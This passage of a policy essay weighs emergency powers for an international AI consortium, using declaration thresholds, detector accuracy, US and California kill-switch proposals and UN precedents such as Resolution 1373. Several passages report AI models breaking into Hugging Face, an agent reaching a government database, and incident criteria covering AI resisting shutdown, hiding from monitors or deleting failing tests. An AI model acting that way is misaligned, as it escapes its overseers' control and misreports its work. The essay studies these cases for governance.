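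Finke's larger complaint was that people confuse emergencies with crises. He compared emergency measures to painkillers, which give short-term relief without treating the cause of the pain. A crisis also involves long-term problems, such as poor health care in the countries where Ebola spread. If officials use emergency measures to address those problems too, the measures have no natural end, and the legal order changes permanently.

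All three authors want legal limits, so this is more a different diagnosis than a rebuttal, but the difference matters for an AI consortium. Suppose the consortium takes control of hospital networks to stop a cyberattack and finds that the software is full of old flaws. Replacing it could take ten years. On Finke's view, the emergency ends when the attack does, and the hospitals and their governments should replace the software under ordinary law. If the consortium stayed until the networks were safe, it would have no obvious date to leave.

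### How sure to be before declaring

Whoever makes the decision will usually have to make it before the facts are clear. A simple calculation shows how likely an emergency should be before declaring one is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, and let

- L be the loss that a declaration averts if the emergency is real;
- C be the cost of a false alarm, such as closed ports and wasted vaccine;
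- R be the cost of any powers that persist afterwards, whether or not the emergency was real.

Declaring costs C with probability 1 − p, and it costs R in either case. Failing to declare costs L with probability p. Declaring is therefore better on average if

pL > (1 − p)C + R

which rearranges to

p > (C + R) / (L + C)

Suppose L is 99 units of harm and C is 1. If all the powers lapse afterwards, R is 0 and the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If lasting powers do 9 units of harm, R is 9 and the threshold is 10/100, or 10%.

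At a threshold of 1%, officials who declared an emergency every time the probability just reached it would be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be acting sensibly, so a false alarm does not prove that the decision was bad. Critics of the WHO's swine flu declaration would therefore need to show more than that the outbreak was mild. They would need to show that the threat looked unlikely in the spring of 2009, or that the declaration was out of proportion to the risk.

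Lasting powers weaken the case for declaring an emergency more than false alarms do, because they cause harm after every declaration, including when the emergency is real. At a threshold of 10%, ten declarations would on average include one real emergency. They would avert 99 units of loss but cause 9 units through the nine false alarms and 90 through the lasting powers, so the world would only break even. If the harm from lasting powers (R) were as large as the loss averted in a real emergency (L), the threshold would be 100%, and no amount of evidence could make declaring worthwhile.

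A warning with a 5% chance of being right is well above the lower threshold and well below the higher one. Governments should declare an emergency on such a warning if they trust the consortium to give its powers back, but wait if they expect it to keep them. A credible promise to return the powers therefore helps to protect people from catastrophe as well as from the consortium, because it lets governments act on weaker evidence.

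The same formula gives a version of the emergency trap. The calculation above assumes that each declaration adds new lasting powers, but a second declaration may add few if the consortium kept most of what it gained from the first. R is then close to zero for the second declaration, and the threshold falls from 10% towards 1%, so later declarations look easier to justify.

The calculation assumes that the response averts the whole loss. If it averted only half, L would be 49.5 and the thresholds would roughly double, to 2% and 20%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a true one. Nor does it include the option of waiting for better evidence, such as a second laboratory result. Officials can often do this, though in a fast epidemic even a short wait is harmful.

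### When the consortium is the witness, or the cause

The WHO collects its evidence from governments, laboratories and journalists, most of which it does not control. A consortium might rely on its own AI systems. Its models could be the first to detect an attack and the only systems able to interpret the evidence, in which case ministers would have to decide whether to believe a warning they could not check.

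If attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose a serious attack is under way on one day in a thousand, and the consortium's detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, it would give 99 true alarms on the 100 days with attacks and 999 false alarms on the 99,900 quiet days. Only about 9% of the alarms would be true, so an alarm would justify a declaration at the 1% threshold but not at the 10% one.

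If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, two alarms on the same day would mean a real attack about 91% of the time. Two detectors built on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add very little. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for an outside detector even if it is somewhat worse than the consortium's, as long as different people built it from different models.

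Outsiders can check some of the consortium's claims without a frontier model. If it reports an engineered virus, any good laboratory can sequence a sample. If it reports a flaw in banking software, an engineer can test whether the flaw can be exploited. Claims about the consortium's own systems would be the hardest to check, because the consortium would hold the activity logs and the model weights.

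The consortium may also have caused the incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI announced it. Two members of Congress proposed a shutdown law within days (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Hugging Face, as a separate company, also had its own records. If a model did its damage inside the consortium's own buildings, there might be no outside organization with records of it.

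A body that has caused an accident has reasons to keep quiet about it. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that developers' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A consortium without rivals would worry less about competition, but by declaring an emergency its staff would still be admitting that the world's only authorised AI developer had lost control of its product.

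In the formula, this shame acts like a private version of R, a harm that the staff suffer whenever they declare. If they put it at 20 units, they will wait until they are 21% sure, when 1% would be right for everyone else. If they would instead enjoy the extra powers, a gain worth 1 unit to them would cancel the harm of a false alarm, and they would declare on any evidence at all. It is hard to predict which motive would win. The directors might stay silent about a leak they could still hide and exaggerate one that had already become public.

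The WHO's history offers a partial remedy. Under its old rules, the WHO could issue recommendations only after the affected government reported an outbreak. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call this a de facto veto, and governments that feared for their trade or prestige often failed to report. The 2005 rules let the WHO use other sources. A consortium's members could let outside companies, data-centre operators and the consortium's own employees report directly to whoever declares the emergency. When the incident involves one of its own models, the consortium should give evidence and leave the decision to others.

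### Shutdown powers proposed in the United States

In late 2026, American lawmakers were working out who may order a company to switch off a dangerous AI system, a smaller version of the same problem. An export-control order to Anthropic in June had shown that the government could already get such a result without declaring an emergency. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

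California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 after a run of rogue AI incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His order asked a panel of experts to consider a shutoff but did not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

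In the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sponsors are Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| | California recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act |
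|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what finding | An emergency, when the company refuses to contain its system | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing |
| What they may order | Immediate shutdown | Action in proportion to the incident, up to shutdown |
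| Review by a court | Not part of the governor's summary | Federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
| Status | Blueprint for a state law | Bill in committee |

The federal bill covers four kinds of incident. The first three occur when an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, does something its developer or operator did not intend that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", occurs when an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

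Only one of the four requires anyone to have been harmed, so the Secretary could act on warning signs. But the Secretary would have to determine that the incident "has occurred", so a 5% chance that a model had escaped would presumably not be enough, even if the calculation above favoured acting on it. The definition of loss of control, though, is very wide. Read literally, it might cover a programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

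The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The Hugging Face intrusion began during an internal test, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than to argue about it during an escape.

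In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The objection fits California's outline better than the federal bill, which names the official and lists the possible orders. The bill is still open to the objection about when those orders would be justified, because it defines loss of control broadly.

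In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Frazier warns that fear of AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. This concern is close to the emergency trap, and polling gives it some support. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. If an official shut down a model on weak evidence, a public this worried might not criticize the decision much. But Frazier's warning goes too far if it rules out any action on early signs of danger, since an escaped AI may be impossible to recall by the time it has hurt someone.

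The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s chip that would have given the American government access to encrypted phone calls. The bill tells the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting infrastructure, but a hospital without a backup would still lose its AI model after a shutdown order.

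Supporters of the bill want a shutdown order to take effect before the company can contest it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company might therefore wait a week for a decision from the official who issued the order, before any judge ruled on the case.

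A rough calculation shows why this may be reasonable. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so a week's shutdown would cost the smallest of them about $10 million. If L is the $100 million in damage that counts as a covered incident, C is $10 million and R is zero, a shutdown is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 9%. A hearing beforehand would give a rogue system time to copy itself. But the largest companies would lose far more than $10 million, the calculation leaves out their customers' losses, and R may not be zero, because the bill sets no date on which an order lapses.

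Whatever the procedure, someone may have to decide before all the information is in, as Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall. Nitzberg suggested designing data-centre chips so that the authorities would have to send a signal every minute to keep a system running. Systems would then shut down by default, and officials would in effect certify each minute that conditions were normal. This would be useful against a fast-moving AI, but whoever controlled the signal could stop every system that depended on it by not sending it, a power close to that of Schmitt's sovereign, who decides when an emergency exists.

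The federal bill is a better model for a consortium than the WHO in one respect. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether there is an emergency but would not build the models or take over the company's work, and so would gain less from declaring one. The company would also have to preserve the model weights and activity records for government inspectors, which would make the evidence harder to destroy. A consortium's charter could copy both rules, but it would be harder to copy the court and legislature that oversee the Secretary, because an international organisation has neither unless its members create them.

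## Whether governments would hand over powers

Declaring an emergency does not by itself let anyone give orders. When the WHO's Director-General declares one, governments receive recommendations, which they may ignore. For the consortium to do more than advise, governments would have to grant it new powers or put up with its taking them. It might want the power to:

- enter private computer networks to trace an attack or install a fix;
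- inspect laboratories and data centres, and take away samples, activity logs or copies of models;
- order companies to halt computing;
- direct factories, hospitals and ports;
- make rules that bind states outside the consortium.

Governments already use some of these powers at home. In April 2021 the FBI, acting on a judge's warrant, removed malicious code from hundreds of American computers without telling the owners first. No judge can issue a warrant for the whole world, so an international body would need permission from each state where it acted, or a legal rule that overrode a refusal. Making rules for non-members is harder still, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it.

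### Five routes to new powers

| Route | What it requires | Whom it could bind |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the charter | Agreement among the founders, or an amendment | Members |
| Implied powers | A power essential to duties the charter already assigns | Members |
| The UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | All UN members |
| Agreements with stricken states | Each state's consent | The states that sign |
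| Acting first | Nobody both able and willing to stop it | Nobody in law, at least initially |

The founders could write an emergency clause into the charter before any crisis, while they have time to argue over its limits. The treaty that created the International Energy Agency in 1974, after an Arab oil embargo, has such a clause. If the group's oil supplies fall by 7%, members must cut consumption and share what they have. The agency's secretariat makes the finding, and the measures begin unless members vote by a special majority to stop them. Governments could accept this automatic rule because it covered one commodity and depended on a quantity anyone could measure, but there is no obvious equivalent of the 7% figure for a rogue AI.

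Forethought's draft treaty has no emergency clause, so its members would have to amend it to grant emergency powers. Two-thirds of the votes might formally be enough, but amendments can be slow to take effect. The WHO's latest amendments took more than a year to come into force, and an unchecked epidemic would have run its course long before then.

Lawyers for the consortium might instead argue that it already had the power by implication. Their best authority would be *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem had killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and the UN wanted to claim damages from the state responsible. Its Charter had no provision on such claims. The court advised that the UN could bring one, because the UN must have the powers essential to its duties even if the Charter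 does not list them. Judge Green Hackworth dissented, arguing that an implied power must serve a power the members had expressly granted.

In *Certain Expenses* (1962) the Court went further. The Soviet Union and France had refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that they considered unlawful. The Court advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the UN. It said that UN action suited to one of the organisation's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers. The two countries still did not pay. The dispute paralysed voting in the General Assembly for most of a session, and in 1965 the United States gave up on enforcing the rule that would have taken away the Soviet Union's vote.

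These opinions would help a consortium more if its charter gave it broad purposes. If its purpose were to "protect humanity from catastrophic risks", its lawyers could call almost any measure essential. If its purpose were research, they might establish a right to sign contracts for virus samples, but hardly a right to close ports.

The Court has also enforced limits of this kind. In 1996 it refused to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. It held that the legality of the weapons lay outside the WHO's field, even though a nuclear war would affect health. A consortium could therefore lack the legal power to save lives in a particular way, even if it were the only body able to do so.

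The Security Council offers the only legal route that reaches every government. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can find that something threatens international peace and impose measures that all UN members must carry out, even if another treaty conflicts with them. It could order every state to admit the consortium's inspectors. In 2013, Resolution 2118 similarly required Syria to give staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons immediate access to any site they needed to inspect. But Syria had already agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and its ally Russia had helped to arrange the deal. Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, went further by placing general duties to fight terrorism on every state.

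The Security Council's record on disease is less impressive. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace, but it gave nobody power to command the response. In 2020 the United States and China quarrelled over whether a resolution on Covid-19 should mention the WHO. The Council adopted its first resolution on the disease on 1 July, more than three months after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic. In it, the Council asked for ceasefires in the world's wars but gave the WHO no new authority.

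Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) could veto a grant of powers to the consortium. Under Forethought's plan, China and Russia would have to let an organisation in which the United States held 52% of the votes inspect their data centres. They might agree if they were desperate for the organisation's remedy, but they would probably try every alternative first.

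Separate agreements with each state would avoid the veto in the UN Security Council. If each of the five permanent members independently had a 90% chance of accepting the consortium's terms, the chance that none would veto them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If every state had the same 90% chance of signing its own agreement, about nine in ten would sign, and one state's refusal would not block the others.

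In 2003 the Solomon Islands invited an Australian-led force to restore order, and its parliament passed a law giving the foreign police and soldiers powers there. A government short of vaccine might similarly let the consortium run its ports in exchange for doses. The agreement would probably be valid however desperate the government was. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter, and refusing to supply a vaccine is not force in that sense. Some developing countries wanted the convention to cover economic pressure as well, but they got only a separate declaration.

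The last possibility is that the consortium acts without permission and governments let it. The WHO's response to SARS in 2003 is a mild example. It advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and later Toronto, although its rules gave it no clear authority to issue such warnings against a government's wishes. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its advice about Toronto within about a week. But two years later, its members revised the rules to let it issue temporary recommendations. A consortium that could break into foreign networks would have more to gain from acting first than the WHO had, but governments would also have more reason to object.

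### What governments did after three earlier crises

Governments might not want to use these legal routes. In March 2026, Chatham House, a research institute in London, addressed the related question of when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. Its researchers used published sources and interviews with crisis experts to compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic. They chose these crises because they differed in scale and in the responses they drew.

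The 2008 financial crisis produced the most change. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and central banks and finance ministries used extraordinary powers to keep banks from failing. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic coordination. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III agreement raised the amount of capital banks must hold. Regulators also began to score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

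Chatham House attributes the speed of this response to four circumstances: all the major economies were suffering at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few officials had enough authority to bypass the usual vetoes. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. But national authorities, rather than the new international bodies, gave banks their orders, and the Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations for its members.

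WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of the NHS trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services. That disruption cost £92 million, and the damage worldwide came to about $8 billion. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address.

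After the WannaCry attack, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks. Its National Cyber Security Centre, though new, had the technical standing to coordinate other organisations. Internationally, the attack changed little, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Chatham House credits the attack with helping to clarify which targets states should leave alone, but diplomats had begun to develop the relevant UN norms by 2015, so WannaCry can at most have strengthened them.

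Covid-19 is the most important case for the consortium because it was global, urgent and caused so many deaths. Governments recorded more than 7 million deaths, and the study cites estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. Yet governments created few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures while China imposed strict lockdowns, and governments competed for vaccines. Chatham House blames disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, national self-interest and a WHO that was already too weak to take charge.

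After the deadliest pandemic in a century, governments eventually negotiated a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025. They included a clause stating that the agreement gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans.

The European Union is an exception. During the pandemic its members let the European Commission negotiate joint vaccine purchases and borrow up to €750 billion for recovery. But the EU already had courts, a budget and decades of shared law, which fits Chatham House's broader finding that crises mostly activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments likewise used an existing body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, to negotiate two nuclear conventions by September. One requires governments to report accidents that could affect other countries and the other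 sets out how a government can ask for help, but neither lets the agency take over a reactor.

From its cases, the study concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if

1. the harm is plain and undeniable;
2. it affects all the major powers about equally;
3. it occurs in a field where people already accept technical experts' authority;
4. the field already has institutions or procedures for coordination.

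Three hand-picked cases cannot establish a general law, and the researchers drew the conditions from the same cases that illustrate them. The conditions are still useful, but they give mixed evidence on whether governments would hand over powers to the consortium. A rogue AI from the consortium's own laboratory would probably lead members to blame one another, as countries did over the origin of Covid-19. An engineered virus might hit one power much harder than another. However, the consortium would already be an institution with staff, money and the best models in the world, so governments would find it much easier to empower than a body they had yet to create.

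Covid-19 is also an imperfect test because the WHO had no vaccine of its own. Several companies developed one, so a government could refuse the WHO's authority without giving up a remedy. If the consortium really had the only remedy, refusing its authority would be far more dangerous. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that fear and mass death do not by themselves make governments surrender powers, but weaker evidence of how governments would treat an organisation they could not do without.

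### The Emergency Platform

Governments have also hesitated to hand over much smaller powers. In March 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" after any shock that affected many countries and several parts of life at once. His examples included pandemics, accidents or attacks involving biological agents, and major disruption in cyberspace.

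The platform would have been a set of procedures for quickly bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies. It would have lasted for a limited period in each crisis. Guterres did not ask for power to command governments, but he would have gained a new power to start the platform without waiting for a vote.

Member states did not give the Secretary-General that authority. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, upheld his role in convening governments during a crisis and asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. Even with Covid-19 fresh in their memories, they wanted to keep control over when an emergency procedure would start. They might be less cautious during a catastrophe, but they would have no agreed procedure to follow.

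### What governments offered in 2026

By September 2026, governments had some experience of AI systems causing trouble. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

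Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the most ambitious appeal. They published it on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries by the next day. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed at the launch.

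*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution for standards, verification and meetings of states. Its signatories also wanted companies to submit to mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Some press reports described the proposed institution as a UN watchdog, but the signatories did not propose that it could shut down a model or enter a data centre without permission.

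The following day, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). In the same debate, Guterres asked for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

China did not sign the call either, but its leaders were friendlier to international rules in general. Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington that week that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China had also just founded its own AI cooperation organisation. Inspection would be the hard part. A consortium's emergency inspectors would want access to confidential model weights and training methods, and Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders such access.

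On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI was making dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. If other members accepted that reasoning, AI would fall within the Council's responsibility for international peace, a first step towards using Chapter VII. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The United States has a veto, so for now his objection matters more than France's argument.

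The experts and executives who briefed the Council did not ask it to command anyone. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid reporting and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua reported these proposals in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

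Two days later, the United States and China agreed on something even narrower. They had decided to hold talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit, they announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where China's State Council wrote "AI".

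*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Without a definition, either side could stay silent about an accident and later say that it had not qualified. The channel could still prevent a disaster, for instance if one government warned the other that an attack on its power grid came from an escaped model, not an army. But the channel does not give either government, or any third body, the right to do anything about the model.

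According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments and leading AI companies met in Paris in November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. Governments were again ready to exchange information. The incidents behind these agreements had done fairly little damage, so the agreements are a poor guide to what governments would concede after a catastrophe. But the reporting arrangements would already be in place, and if crises mostly activate existing mechanisms, governments would probably use them first.

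### Whether to prepare agreements in advance

Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis so that they do not have to start from scratch during one. Its example is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. Supporters had a full draft ready years before governments could agree on it, and the draft helped governments move quickly when they adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

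An agreement of this kind should have a fixed core in which states settle the main obligations, the language and the general approach to enforcement. It should also have separate parts that governments can choose to suit the crisis. "Red lines" agreed beforehand could trigger particular procedures, such as reporting a threat when somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that governments can agree on much before a catastrophe. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that the United States needs little from other countries to govern AI, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. Checking compliance would expose military and commercial secrets. Smaller countries have little to bargain with, and governments disagree about how important AI is.

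He thinks even a deal that suited everyone today might collapse, because governments would change their minds about AI faster than diplomats could finish the treaty. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became a major political issue, national leaders reopened compromises that lower officials had reached, and the law almost failed.

Leicht expects governments to act narrowly, after something has gone wrong. His main example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of the United States, China and Russia. It did not last, and he takes that as a warning that even narrow agreements need preparation. He also fears a repeat of the Treaty of Versailles, when angry leaders ignored their experts. So he too wants workable proposals "in the drawer", written in parts that tired politicians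 could adopt at a crisis meeting.

Chatham House and Leicht therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both expect a crisis to make an agreement possible, and both want modular drafts. Chatham House hopes that states will settle the core of an agreement in advance, while Leicht expects them to reopen whatever they settle and would leave the drafting mostly to outside experts. The record of 2026 supports Leicht on the major powers. The Kigali example is also less encouraging than it looks, because its drafters were amending an ozone treaty that had worked for decades and that every country had joined, and frontier AI has no such treaty.

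Neither proposal would hand emergency powers to a consortium. Chatham House would give them to national governments, which could demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions once defined conditions were met, subject to court scrutiny. It thinks a formal international organisation for AI crises may become feasible, but for now it would start with teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes.

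If a catastrophe came after a consortium existed, however, its staff could bring their own draft to the crisis meeting, and ministers with no other text might sign it. Drafting an alternative beforehand would help even if no government committed to it. The alternative could let the consortium enter named networks for a stated purpose and leave every other decision to national authorities. A government that needed the consortium's help could then sign that text instead of a general grant of power.

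## Resolution 1373: how an emergency measure became standing law

In Resolution 1373, the Security Council placed new duties on every government at once. It adopted the resolution seventeen days after the terrorist attacks on the United States of 11 September 2001. The duties had no time limit and still apply. The resolution is one of the closest precedents for the third and fourth premises of the argument, in which a body gains exceptional powers during a catastrophe and keeps them afterwards.

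### Three minutes in September 2001

According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting on 28 September began at 10.50 p.m. and ended at 10.53. All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1373, and none debated it in public. The UN's other 174 member governments had no vote.

The Council used its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In its resolutions, "decides" normally introduces an order and "calls upon" a request. The Council decided that all states must:

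- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts;
- freeze the assets of people who commit, attempt or assist such acts;
- stop anyone in their territory from giving those people money or financial services;
- deny safe haven to anyone who finances, plans, supports or commits terrorist acts;
- treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, with punishments to match;
- help with one another's criminal investigations and control their borders.

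The resolution also called upon states to exchange intelligence, join the existing treaties on terrorism and check that asylum seekers had not taken part in terrorist acts. It created a Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and called upon every state to report to it within 90 days. This was formally a request, but the Council also said it was determined to take "all necessary steps" to see the resolution carried out, and every UN member eventually sent in at least one report.

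The resolution required every government to punish terrorist acts but did not define terrorism, so each government could decide for itself which acts counted. It mentioned human rights only once, in the paragraph on refugees, and set no date for its expiry or review. Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) reports that the committee's experts, whose own mandate expires unless the Council renews it, still visit countries to assess their compliance. In October 2025, twenty-four years after the vote, the experts met with the UN's human rights office to discuss the definition of terrorist acts.

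### Why lawyers called it legislation

The Council had bound every state before Resolution 1373. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it required all governments to ban almost all trade with Iraq. But that ban resembled a police order more than a law, because it concerned one country and one invasion, and the Council lifted most of it in 2003.

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) identifies three features that made Resolution 1373 different. Its duties were abstract (they concerned terrorism in general, not a particular attack), general (they applied to all states) and indefinite (they had no end date). In these respects the resolution was more like a law against burglary than an order to arrest a particular burglar.

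States normally make general rules for themselves by treaty, and they already had a treaty on terrorist financing. The UN General Assembly had adopted it in December 1999, but by September 2001 only four states had ratified it, of the 22 needed for it to take effect. The Security Council took several of the treaty's main provisions and imposed them on all states. It left out one of the treaty's most important limits, the definition of the acts that nobody may finance, which covers violence meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to frighten a population or put pressure on a government.

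Defenders of the resolution can reply that states consented when they joined the UN. Article 25 of the Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 41 lets the Council choose among measures short of force. The permanent members have always maintained that Resolution 1373 was within these powers, but several international lawyers whom Kreuder-Sonnen cites concluded that it was not. The disagreement is about what states consented to in 1945. The Council exceeded its powers if states wanted a body to deal with particular dangers as they arose, but it may not have if they wanted it to do whatever peace required. No international court has settled the matter.

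### A leap rather than a creep

Kreuder-Sonnen calls this kind of change an authority leap, a sudden expansion of an international organisation's power that its supporters justify by the needs of a crisis. He contrasts it with mission creep, in which officials gradually stretch their instructions and member states barely notice.

If an AI consortium's security staff tested members' computer networks first by invitation, then routinely, and after some years without asking, that would be mission creep. If ministers let the staff into every network on the night of an attack, that would be an authority leap. A leap is much easier to notice than mission creep, but people may be too frightened to object. Colombia had a seat on the Security Council in 2001, and its deputy ambassador, Andrés Franco, later said, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

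A leap expands a body's power horizontally when the body takes over other institutions' work and so escapes their checks. The Council had acted as a kind of executive, but in 2001 it began to make general law, which states had previously made by negotiating treaties. A leap also expands power vertically, by cutting into the rights of those who must obey the body. States lost the right to stay out of these rules. Individuals' rights could also suffer, most directly under the Council's separate terrorist blacklists, which European courts criticised in the Kadi judgments. A consortium would expand its power horizontally if its staff wrote emergency rules that only its members were entitled to write, and vertically if it entered a network against the owner's wishes.

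The United States, the Council's most powerful member, drafted most of Resolution 1373, with occasional help from Britain. It modelled the text on its own laws, so it had almost nothing to change at home. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks an international organisation cannot take a step this large unless its strongest members at least tolerate it.

This makes it harder to say who decided on the exception, in Schmitt's sense. The United States wrote the text, the Council gave it legal force, and national parliaments and police put it into practice. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone studying emergency rule beyond the state has to give up Schmitt's picture of a single sovereign, because the authority is spread among many actors.

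One of these writers, Astrid Séville, doubts that recent emergencies in Western democracies were states of exception, since nobody suspended the whole legal order. The same could be said of Resolution 1373, because the Council claimed to be applying the Charter. But an organisation can gain much power without suspending its constitution by reading it more broadly than before, if nobody can stop it. A consortium's lawyers would probably also prefer reinterpreting its founding text to suspending it.

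### The objectors of 2004

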